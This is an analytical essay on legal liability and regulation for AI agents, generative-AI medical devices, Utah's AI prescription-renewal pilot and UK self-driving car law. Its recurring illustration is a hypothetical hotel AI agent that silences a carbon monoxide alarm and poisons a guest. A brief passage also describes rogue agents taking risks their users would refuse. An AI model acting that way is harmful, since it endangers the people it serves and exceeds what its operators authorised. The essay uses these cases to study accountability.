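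Some of her factual claims are too strong. She writes that the hardware makes variation in a model's answers unavoidable, but Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers by changing the software. She also writes that the leading companies publish no tests showing how their systems can go wrong, yet one of her own examples, a Claude model that stocked a vending machine with tungsten cubes, comes from a report by its developer, Anthropic. Neither mistake affects her main argument, which is about who is in a position to find out how these systems can go wrong. A more serious problem is that a court that took "expect the unexpected" literally could treat every harm as foreseeable, which would in effect impose strict liability.

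Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should apply objective standards to AI programs, because many legal rules depend on what a person intended and current programs have no intentions in the human sense. Otherwise, replacing a person with a program might remove the liability. Under their proposal, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and would hold the people behind it to a standard of reasonable care or higher. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

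This principle changes the hotel case. If a porter had silenced the alarm, the guest would not have to show that the hotel could have foreseen it. The court would ask whether a reasonable porter would have done it, and the hotel would generally have to pay for his carelessness at work because it employs him. Any reasonable porter knows what a carbon monoxide alarm is for. The poisoning was hard to foresee when the hotel installed the agent, but easy to foresee when the agent switched off the alarm. If courts judge the agent's act as they would judge the porter's, the guest avoids much of the foreseeability problem.

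Ayres and Balkin use the comparison with people only in some cases. If a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. They also expect users to check a model's claims before publishing them, at least until models invent things so rarely that users can reasonably rely on them. The care a user owes therefore depends on how often the model fails, as it does for lawyers who check a model's citations.

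In *The Reasonable Robot*, the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the law should treat human and machine behaviour alike when they do the same job. When a machine is safer than the person it replaces, he would hold it to the standard of a reasonable person instead of applying strict liability. Suppose that hotel porters injure ten guests a year, three of them through carelessness, while AI agents doing the same work would injure four. Under negligence law, hotels pay only for the three careless injuries. If strict liability made the agents' suppliers pay for all four, the agents would cost more in damages despite injuring fewer than half as many people, and some hotels might keep the porters for that reason. The Product Liability Directive is less harsh than this example, because a claimant must prove a defect, and an injury alone doesn't prove one.

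Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers nobody has asked them to find. Suppose a test programme would cost the software firm €200,000 and prevent injuries worth €500,000. If no court would consider the tests part of reasonable care, a firm liable only for negligence saves €200,000 by skipping them, while a strictly liable firm saves €300,000 by running them. The firm can also spread the remaining cost across all its customers through its prices, whereas the guest would bear it alone. These are good reasons to prefer strict liability for errors that only a developer could find. Abbott's objection matters more when the machine replaces a more dangerous human service.

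### Why an agent is harder to supervise than an employee

Reed and colleagues reject the idea that regulators should treat AI agents as employees, because agents are less predictable. They write that a business using an agent sets the goal but leaves the means to the agent, which can use software tools, recruit other AI systems and act without anyone's approval. Businesses also set goals for their staff and are responsible for what staff do. But an agent may confuse correlation with cause, or tolerate risks that its user would refuse, and it can't give a reliable account of why it acted. An employee may also give an excuse instead of the real reason, but a manager has a lifetime's experience of judging what people say.

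Knowledge and control are also spread along the supply chain. The model's developer knows its general weaknesses but not that a hotel will connect it to alarms. The software firm knows about hotels but may not know what the developer found in testing. The hotel knows its own building but little about the model. Some dangers arise only when the model, the software and the building are combined, and commercial secrecy discourages the companies from sharing what they know. A rule that puts all the responsibility on the hotel punishes the party least able to fix the model. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also give the suppliers duties, especially to share information.

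Despite these good reasons to expect trouble from the comparison, Reed and colleagues end up close to it. Where performance is measurable, as in reading medical scans, they suggest regulators set minimum standards that at least match human performance. Elsewhere, they think the most workable test for now is whether the agent did at least as well as a person would have done. With this human benchmark, experienced people can judge the result, as doctors judge doctors. Reed and colleagues accept that users will have to live with the risk of a rogue agent, as they already do with a rogue employee. The benchmark works well for the silenced alarm, which any porter would recognise as a blunder. But it can be applied only after the agent has acted, so it is little help to the hotel in deciding whether to connect the agent to the alarms.

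British financial supervision shows how much a regulator can achieve by demanding results. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to achieve set outcomes for customers and makes named senior managers personally responsible. In theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant, so a bank couldn't excuse a bad decision by saying that its agent was unpredictable. The Dutch data protection authority has already rejected a similar excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate.

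In practice the FCA's duty is less strict. According to Reed and colleagues, regulators issue guidance and treat firms that follow it more leniently. Regulators also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for one failure in a firm with sound procedures. The result is a standard of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. Foreseeability still matters under this standard, because a firm shows diligence by identifying and controlling risks, and it can't do that for risks it didn't foresee. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA, acknowledges that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI-mediated decision, and leaves the question to future reform.

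Unpredictability also makes it harder to learn from failures. Supervisors usually look for patterns in past breaches and warn other firms. Reed and colleagues argue that one breach by an agent is little guide to whether that agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. They want supervisors to watch systems while they run, with access to live logs and perhaps the power to suspend them. Since no human team could watch that many decisions, the Mills Review recommends that the FCA develop AI agents for supervision. The FCA would then depend on AI systems too, and would need to know how often they miss problems.

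Finance is also exposed to correlated errors. If many banks use agents built on similar models, the agents may all start selling the same asset at once without any agreement. Investors can also panic together without a plan, so Reed and colleagues exaggerate the contrast with people when they call human correlated behaviour "always intentional". But agents could sell together faster and on a larger scale. A parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

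Britain has also begun to supervise suppliers. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if the failure of its services could threaten the financial system. Such a company must assess itself every year, rehearse incidents and undergo an annual review. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. The scheme puts duties on companies that banks can't control, but it is mainly about keeping services running, so a model that is always available could pass most of those tests even if it gives every bank the same bad advice.

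### Whether liability makes people more careful

The economic case for liability assumes that companies respond to it, and the best evidence on this comes from American medicine. Many states cap the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. If that threat makes hospitals safer, patients should come to more harm after a state adopts a cap. Zabinski and Black tested this in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* by tracking preventable complications in hospitals before and after several states introduced caps. They compared these states with states without new caps, to account for changes affecting hospitals everywhere. Preventable complications rose in the states with new caps relative to the others.

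Mello and colleagues are more sceptical. Most of the studies they reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* found no significant link between liability pressure and the quality of care. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Many studies looked at deaths or readmissions, which depend heavily on how ill the patients were, so they could easily miss a modest change in hospitals' care. Preventable complications are a more sensitive measure. But Zabinski and Black relied on a few states, and something else that changed there at about the same time could have distorted their result. The evidence suggests that liability can reduce harm in medicine, but it doesn't support much confidence that it reliably does.

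AI companies may respond more strongly to liability than doctors do. Insurers pay most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium usually depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. A software firm that loses a case can correct the fault in every copy, and its insurer may insist on tests before renewing the policy. But liability can also discourage firms from looking for faults. Reed and colleagues warn that a firm that monitors its system closely collects evidence that it knew about a danger, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. Strict liability reduces this problem because ignorance is no longer much of a defence, though the records may still help a claimant prove a defect. No form of liability does much to deter a company from risking harm that far exceeds its assets.

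## The FDA's idea of testing medical AI as clinicians are tested

Doctors must qualify before they treat patients. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, suggested that some AI products could qualify in a similar way. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers products such as a chatbot that advises patients about their medicines. The FDA calls the approach "competency assessment" and says the training and evaluation of physicians inspired it.

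Reviewers usually test medical software by comparing its outputs with the expected ones for a representative set of inputs, which is hard to do with generative AI. In a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA doubts that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative AI devices. Manufacturers can't test every question a user might ask, just as examiners can't test medical students on every case they will see in practice. Coleman had already argued in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) that the FDA built its review system for products with predictable outputs, and that some faults in AI devices take time to appear.

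The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it sets no evidence requirements for manufacturers. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. Rules for generative AI could take just as long.

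The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, describes a near exception called UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the user but follows a fixed protocol, so the part that matters most for safety should be repeatable.

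### Placing a device on two axes

Suppose a company wants to sell a phone app to people with diabetes. Every evening the user tells the app about the day's blood sugar readings, meals and exercise, and a language model recommends a dose of long-acting insulin. A dose that is much too high can cause a seizure or death.

The FDA would judge the app's risk on two axes. One describes how independently a device acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

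- The device gives information without steering anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease.
- It directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to go to an emergency department.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts on its own.

The other axis rates the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both act with the same independence.

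The insulin app directs the user to act, and the consequences of an error can be severe. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites advice on adjusting insulin as an example of high risk, even though such advice is only information. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk. The app's maker couldn't lower its risk ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to each recommendation, because the FDA looks at what the advice leads people to do. Connecting the app to an insulin pump would raise the risk further.

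The FDA is also considering whether to treat devices for patients as riskier than devices for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. It is concerned about long conversations too. A user might start by asking how insulin works and end up being told to skip tonight's dose, so testers would have to follow whole conversations.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's axes to an existing standard for medical devices, which assesses the probability and severity of harm. Independence is a rough stand-in for probability, since a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone if nobody checks it. But independence doesn't account for how often the device is wrong. An app that recommends a dangerous dose one evening in ten and one that does so one evening in a million would sit at the same point on the grid. A manufacturer can use the grid to decide how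 much evidence to collect, but only testing can distinguish the two apps.

### The exam

Testing would begin with what the FDA calls benchmarking, a large set of standard tests that involve no patients. The manufacturer would run them on the finished app, not just on the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The example questions here are invented.

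| What the FDA would test | A question for the insulin app |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does it send a confused, sweating user for urgent help without doing the same to everyone with a headache? |
| Staying within its scope | Does it refuse when a user pleads for advice on chest pain medicine? |
| Calibration and deferral | Does it admit uncertainty when two readings conflict? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know which other drugs lower blood sugar? |
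| Gathering information | Does it ask whether the user has eaten? |
| Calculation and measurement | Does it notice a reading in the wrong unit? |
| Communication | Can someone who reads poorly understand the dose? |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Does the dose change if the user rewords the day's events? |
| Performance across groups | Does it understand users with strong accents? |
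| Agentic competencies | If it can order supplies, does it ask before placing an order it can't cancel? |

Reproducibility therefore remains, but only as part of one of the ten elements. That element includes repeated runs to test repeatability and paraphrases to test stability. The scope tests check whether the app stays within its bounds, though passing them only makes a violation less likely. None of these tests requires the app to give identical answers. An FDA advisory committee had earlier discussed how temperature settings affect a device's responses and recommended telling users that outputs may not be reproducible, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

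Repeated runs are useful even if nobody minds small changes in the dose. Suppose the exam contains 500 cases, and in ten of them the app recommends a dangerous dose one time in twenty. Overall, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If the tester runs each case once, the chance of seeing any dangerous dose is

1 − 0.95¹⁰

or about 40 percent, so the app will probably look perfect. If the tester runs each case 20 times, the chance is above 99.9 percent. The app's variability makes the exam longer, but it doesn't prevent the tester from finding the fault. A medical student would hardly agree to sit the same paper 20 times.

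One exam for the app can also cover every copy the company sells, so it makes sense to spend far more on it than on examining one doctor. But a fault the exam misses would be in every copy.

Innolitics reports that the FDA is concerned about public test questions because they may have been in a model's training data, may be too easy for current models, or may not represent real patients. A company would learn little from a high score if its model had memorised the answers.

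Somebody also has to mark thousands of free-text answers. The FDA wants the examiners, including any language model used as one, to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics likes the idea of automated marking, and suggests that experts could mark 1,000 reports to train an automated marker instead of marking all 10,000 themselves. This would save them work, but models from unconnected companies often share mistakes, so an automated marker could approve an error because it would have made the same one. Experts would need to keep marking a random sample, including answers that the automated marker had passed.

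### Supervised practice

Because exam results are an imperfect guide to practice, the FDA would follow the exam with what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, which give the device progressively more contact with real care:

1. Testers run the device on records of past patients.
2. The device works alongside real care, but nobody acts on its outputs. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
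3. Actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

The FDA says it may not require a prospective study for every device. The poison ivy adviser might need only the past records, whereas the insulin app would probably need a prospective study as well.

In shadow deployment, 300 people with diabetes might describe their day to the app for ten evenings and then take the dose their clinic had already set. That would produce 3,000 recommendations without exposing anyone to them. But this would be weaker evidence than one recommendation for each of 3,000 patients, because anything unusual about a patient, such as their kidney function, would affect all ten of their recommendations. The study also couldn't show what people do with the app's advice. Some might ignore a sound recommendation, or forget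 they had taken the dose and take it again.

Researchers then have to decide what counts as good enough. The FDA suggests two human benchmarks: a panel of clinicians whose consensus represents the accepted standard of care, or a "median clinician in practice". Whether an app passes can depend on which one they choose. Suppose a typical diabetes nurse picks an acceptable dose in 80 percent of difficult cases. If five such nurses judge each case independently, at least three will be right in 94 percent of cases. An app that is right in 87 percent would do better than the typical nurse but worse than the panel.

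Real nurses would share some mistakes, so the panel's advantage would be smaller. Panels of experts can also be wrong, as the disagreements among expert pathologists suggest. But a panel is still a better source of correct answers than a single clinician, whose answers better reflect the care people actually get. Researchers could use both by marking the app and a group of nurses against the same panel's answers.

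Even that comparison can mislead if it counts all errors equally, because the app's rare mistakes may be much larger than the nurse's. The critics argue that a machine should be tested the same way as a person, which is reasonable here only if the test counts dangerous errors separately from small ones.

A lower benchmark could also be justified. Many people with diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments without asking anyone, so the app would often replace the patient's own guess. An app that is worse than a specialist but much better than guessing could prevent a lot of harm. It could also do harm if people who now see a specialist stop going. Manufacturers would therefore need to say whom the app is for and what care those people would otherwise receive. The FDA asks a related question about devices that clinicians use, where it may make more sense to test the clinician and the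 device together.

The FDA concedes that some of these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to show reliably whether patients do better. It asks for advice on how large they should be. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the exam, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual shift in performance as patients, data or the software change.

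Innolitics, which proposed such a trade to the FDA in 2024, thinks the arguments strongly favor it. A study before sale tests one version of the product on one group of people, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics would benefit from the change, since its clients make these devices, but its point that a study tests only one version is a good one. The insulin app's language model may come from another company, which could update it without asking and make the earlier tests outdated.

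The argument is weaker for a device that can kill someone within hours. Suppose the app recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 times, and the company releases it to 10,000 people after very little testing. They receive 70,000 recommendations a week, of which 70 are dangerous. If clinicians review a random 100 of them each week, they have only a 9.5 percent chance of seeing a dangerous one. On average they would take more than ten weeks to find the first, and by then the app would have made over 700 dangerous recommendations. Testing the app on 3,000 varied cases before release would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault.

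Monitoring works much better if the release is gradual. With 100 users, the app makes 700 recommendations a week, and clinicians could check every one before the patient takes the dose. They would probably find a dangerous recommendation within a couple of weeks and could stop it. Repeating the exam also helps detect changes caused by updates. Innolitics has suggested running a fixed set of tests every night, which would reveal a sudden change in the model by morning if the tests covered the affected cases.

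So trading early tests for later monitoring makes sense for the poison ivy adviser, because its mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. The insulin app would need both. The FDA could use its own consequences axis to help decide how much evidence each manufacturer may defer.

The proposal may also be hard to put into practice. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows evidence gathered after a device's release to resolve some uncertainty, but says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that guidance. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. That could be a serious problem, because the FDA would give up evidence it can demand today in return for evidence it might be unable to obtain later.

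Changes to a device raise a similar problem of control. A manufacturer can already agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. This is harder when another company makes the changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed voluntary file in which the developer of a language model would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite. According to Innolitics, the file could include known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. But the FDA recognises that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A device maker may do better with a contract that forbids unannounced updates.

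### What the comments asked for

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters gave the FDA conflicting advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and medical technology firms all took part.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supports the risk framework but wants it to be more precise. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on the views of device manufacturers and model developers, among others, it objects that the FDA's paper gives no consistent way to place a device on either axis, so two companies could describe almost identical products differently. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns against sharp boundaries that would impose very different burdens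 on similar devices. Companies might then design their products to fall just inside the easier category.

The insulin app could avoid the rules by saying that people with similar readings often take 22 units, instead of "take 22 units tonight". The FDA says it will look at substance and that directiveness is a matter of degree. That deals with crude attempts to avoid the rules, but it gives reviewers more discretion, which is the Chamber's complaint. Worked examples would help both sides. Sharp boundaries are also hard to avoid entirely, since American law already sorts medical devices into three classes. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how its grid would relate to those classes.

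The Chamber also opposes treating devices for patients as riskier by default. It would instead judge risk by how the output leads to a medical decision and who reviews it first. This is a sensible test, but the insulin app would still count as risky because its users act within minutes and without review. An app that only prepares questions for the next appointment would count as less risky.

The Chamber likewise objects to the word "competency". It fears that a general claim of competence would suggest human-like abilities, and it wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. The FDA would also test each device for its intended use, so the two positions are closer than they look. But the Chamber is right that comparing devices to clinicians can mislead, because people who hear that an app has passed its "boards" may assume that it can do the other things a doctor can do.

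Lenz goes further and argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. She is more concerned that the paper does not explain how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary, because manufacturers must set the passing standard before they test. For the insulin app, the standard might be no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000. A comparison with clinicians could supply that number, but only after someone has measured how often clinicians make dangerous mistakes on the same cases.

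Healthcare providers are more worried about who will be held responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The companies largely are best equipped to evaluate faults in the model, but they may know little about the conditions in which a device is used, such as whether a hospital's staff have time to check its advice. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

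The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that AI should assist doctors, under their oversight, and should not make decisions autonomously. That position is hard to reconcile with holding developers solely responsible. If a doctor has to approve every recommendation, a patient will reasonably ask why the doctor approved a bad one. The doctor's share of responsibility should depend on what she could realistically check, and a doctor who gets ten seconds for each approval can fairly say she could not have caught the error.

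Digital Health Insights doubts that testing a device against an average clinician fits easily with legal liability. A device could match the median clinician overall and still make a mistake that any competent clinician would have avoided. If that mistake injured a patient, a court would focus on it rather than on the device's average performance.

### From exams to a licence

The FDA's comparison with doctors comes from a wider debate about licensing AI. Innolitics lists three academic works that the FDA cites, by Patel and Blumenthal, by Freyer and colleagues, and by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. Bergman and colleagues propose that an AI system pass exams, practise under supervision and then receive a limited licence that it must renew. Bressman, Shachar and Stern have also argued for licensing medical AI.

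The FDA's paper adopts the exams and supervised practice used for clinicians, but not the licence. The FDA would still authorise a product for a stated use. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A medical licence covers a much wider range of work. A newly qualified doctor may legally do many things she has never done before, and the system relies on her to know her limits and ask for help. Testers would have to show that an AI system does this reliably before a general licence made sense.

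A limited, renewable licence suits software better. The insulin app's licence could cover adults with stable type 2 diabetes for two years, and expire earlier if the model changed. To renew it, the company would have to show that the app still works, whereas ordinary FDA clearance has no expiry date. Withdrawing the licence would also stop every copy at once, so the regulator could stop a widespread fault far faster than a medical board could deal with thousands of careless doctors. But patients who depended on the app would lose it immediately, so the company would need a plan for them.

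The analogy is less convincing when it comes to discipline. A doctor who might lose her livelihood has a reason to be careful with each patient. Discipline can't deter an app, so it has to deter the company, which can make the product safer through testing and design but can't take more care over one particular conversation. The evidence the company has to produce in advance therefore matters more.

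Doctors' representatives reject licences for AI altogether. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March asked it to draft laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing, and to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA answers "Not AI". Doctors have a financial interest in this position, but there is also a good reason for it. The word "licence" could lead patients to assume that an AI system has a doctor's general judgement and duties, when it has been tested only on a narrow task. Regulators could avoid much of the confusion by calling the authorisation a permit.

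### Utah's prescription renewals

Regulators can also learn by trying a product under special conditions. Britain's medicines regulator does this through its AI Airlock programme, working with companies on the evidence that new AI devices need. Utah has gone further by letting an AI system renew real prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for an approved company for one to three years, and in January 2026 the state announced an agreement with a company called Doctronic.

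The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system only to continue an existing treatment unchanged, and excludes controlled or addictive drugs. These limits bound the system's behaviour and prevent some of the worst possible errors before anyone measures its error rate.

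According to Medical Economics (2026), a chatbot asks the patient set questions about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in health and whether they have been taking the drug. The system looks for warning signs and dangerous combinations. If it finds none, it sends the order to a pharmacy, usually for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If it finds something unusual or is uncertain, it is supposed to pass the case to a human clinician. On the FDA's axes, the finished version would act on its own, and the consequences would depend on the drug.

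Doctors must review the AI system's first 250 renewal decisions in each class of drugs before it can handle that class alone. (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes this as a review of the first 250 patients.) This resembles a junior doctor's supervised practice, except that the same system that passed the review handles every later patient.

If doctors find no dangerous decisions in 250 reviews, the true rate is probably below about 1.2 percent. If the system makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 renewals, 250 reviews have only a 22 percent chance of including one. A pilot that renewed a million prescriptions at that rate would make 1,000 dangerous decisions. The reviews therefore work well for finding common mistakes but poorly for rare ones. Doctors could keep checking a random sample after the first 250, giving more attention to the drugs that do most harm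 when a renewal is wrong.

Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system. The insurance gives an injured patient a better chance of compensation, which meets part of the critics' demand for accountability, but future patients can't use it to judge how likely an injury is.

The evidence so far comes mostly from Doctronic. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a study that the company released in July 2025, before the pilot. Its system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five telehealth urgent-care cases, and chose a treatment plan in line with theirs in 99 percent. Those results helped persuade Utah's officials, but they are only indirect evidence about renewals. Someone with a sore throat has a new complaint to describe, while someone renewing blood pressure tablets may feel well even though a blood test shows that the drug is damaging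 their kidneys.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed the prescription and the doctor would not have. Once the system works alone, nobody will stop such renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

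Not all of these should be counted as errors. A doctor may have wanted a routine check-up first or been too cautious. Two doctors reviewing the same requests would also disagree sometimes. If they disagreed on 9 percent of the renewals, the system's record would look much like another doctor's, but if they disagreed on only 2 percent, it would look much worse. Utah could measure how often doctors disagree by having a second doctor judge a sample of requests without seeing the first doctor's decision or the system's. That would also reduce the risk that reviewers simply go along with the software's recommendation.

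The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, so their agreement needs an outside check. The state's AI office has started an independent review. At the launch, Utah said it would also track safety, cost, access and whether patients keep taking their medicines, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. These measures matter because refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may be worse off than one whose renewal should have been checked more closely.

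Another dispute is about what the system should know before it decides. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to the records kept by the patient's usual doctor. It weighed the benefits of access against the information clinicians in the United States ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison applies a human benchmark to the information used in a decision, and it has some force. If doctors often renew a drug without seeing the full record, it seems odd to forbid a machine to do the same.

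But people sometimes forget a diagnosis or don't know about a test result, and even skilled questioning won't recover it. Software with access to the record could retrieve a kidney test in a second. The best argument against strictly requiring records is that some patients have none the system can reach, and they may be the people who find it hardest to see a doctor. Utah could require the system to use a record when one is available, and to send riskier cases to a clinician when none is.

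The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the pilot had alarmed doctors, lawyers and public health experts. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) quotes an article about the pilot by the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who wrote that physicians must trust that someone has "rigorously evaluated" such systems before they become part of care. The staged review partly meets that demand, and the pilot is less reckless than it might sound. As of the summer of 2026, it was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the system's decisions.

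## Self-driving cars and the competent human driver

British law already requires self-driving cars to be compared with people, whereas the FDA has only suggested comparing medical AI with clinicians. The aim of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and a company must satisfy the government that its cars are safe before they may drive themselves on public roads. There is also more data for this comparison than in medicine. Police have recorded crashes for decades, and the American company Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

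### The careful and competent driver

Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise only vehicles that pass a "self-driving test". The car must be able to drive without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road should therefore fail, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The car must also drive safely, which the Act defines as meeting an "acceptably safe standard", and legally, which it defines as having an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament therefore accepted that authorised cars will sometimes crash or break the law.

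The phrase "careful and competent" is close to one in British criminal law, under which people commit careless driving if they drive worse than a competent and careful driver. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and they should make the roads safer overall. A car could achieve the second aim without the first. Suppose average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and careful, sober drivers have two. A system that has three would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but it would still be less safe than careful, sober drivers.

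The government published draft principles in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), which set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument supports them, since engineers can improve a car's software far more easily than anyone can improve a driver's brain. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one, and that exceeding international rules would delay cars that could save lives. The point about delay is reasonable, but the one about measurement is weaker, because the government also concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged.

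The draft lists ten principles rather than a definition, most of which describe how a car should behave. It should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, respond safely to the emergency services and operate only within its design limits. Officials have already adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

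The fifth principle is that self-driving vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner", which the draft explains as driving in a way other road users understand and signalling clearly. This is different from repeatability, because a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag is repeatable but would surprise the driver behind it.

### Who answers when the car drives itself

The Act divides a driver's responsibilities among several parties. The company that gets a car authorised, probably its manufacturer or software developer, becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and must make sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If the car can complete whole journeys without a person in charge, it also needs a licensed operator. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* lists keeping the car roadworthy and responding to breakdowns among the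 operator's duties. In other cars, a person who can take over remains on board. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the law firm Ashfords, explains that this person is not responsible for the car's driving in self-driving mode but still has other duties, such as taking over when the car properly signals them to.

Under an earlier Act from 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to work out which of these parties was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is badly hurt.

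This is most of what critics of predictability rules ask for, because the law names in advance who must answer for a crash. But Parliament also requires the car to be tested before it goes on the road.

Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. The government plans to have the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no one had used it by September. London's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, have ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human in the car. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers the criteria for allowing driverless services in the capital, including road danger, congestion and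 how the cars interact with the emergency services.

### The United Nations regulation

Manufacturers sell the same cars in many countries, so governments agree many vehicle standards through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules consist of two documents, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Regulation No. 185 suits countries such as Britain, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation can also be used in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The British government expected Regulation No. 185 to come into force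 in early 2027.

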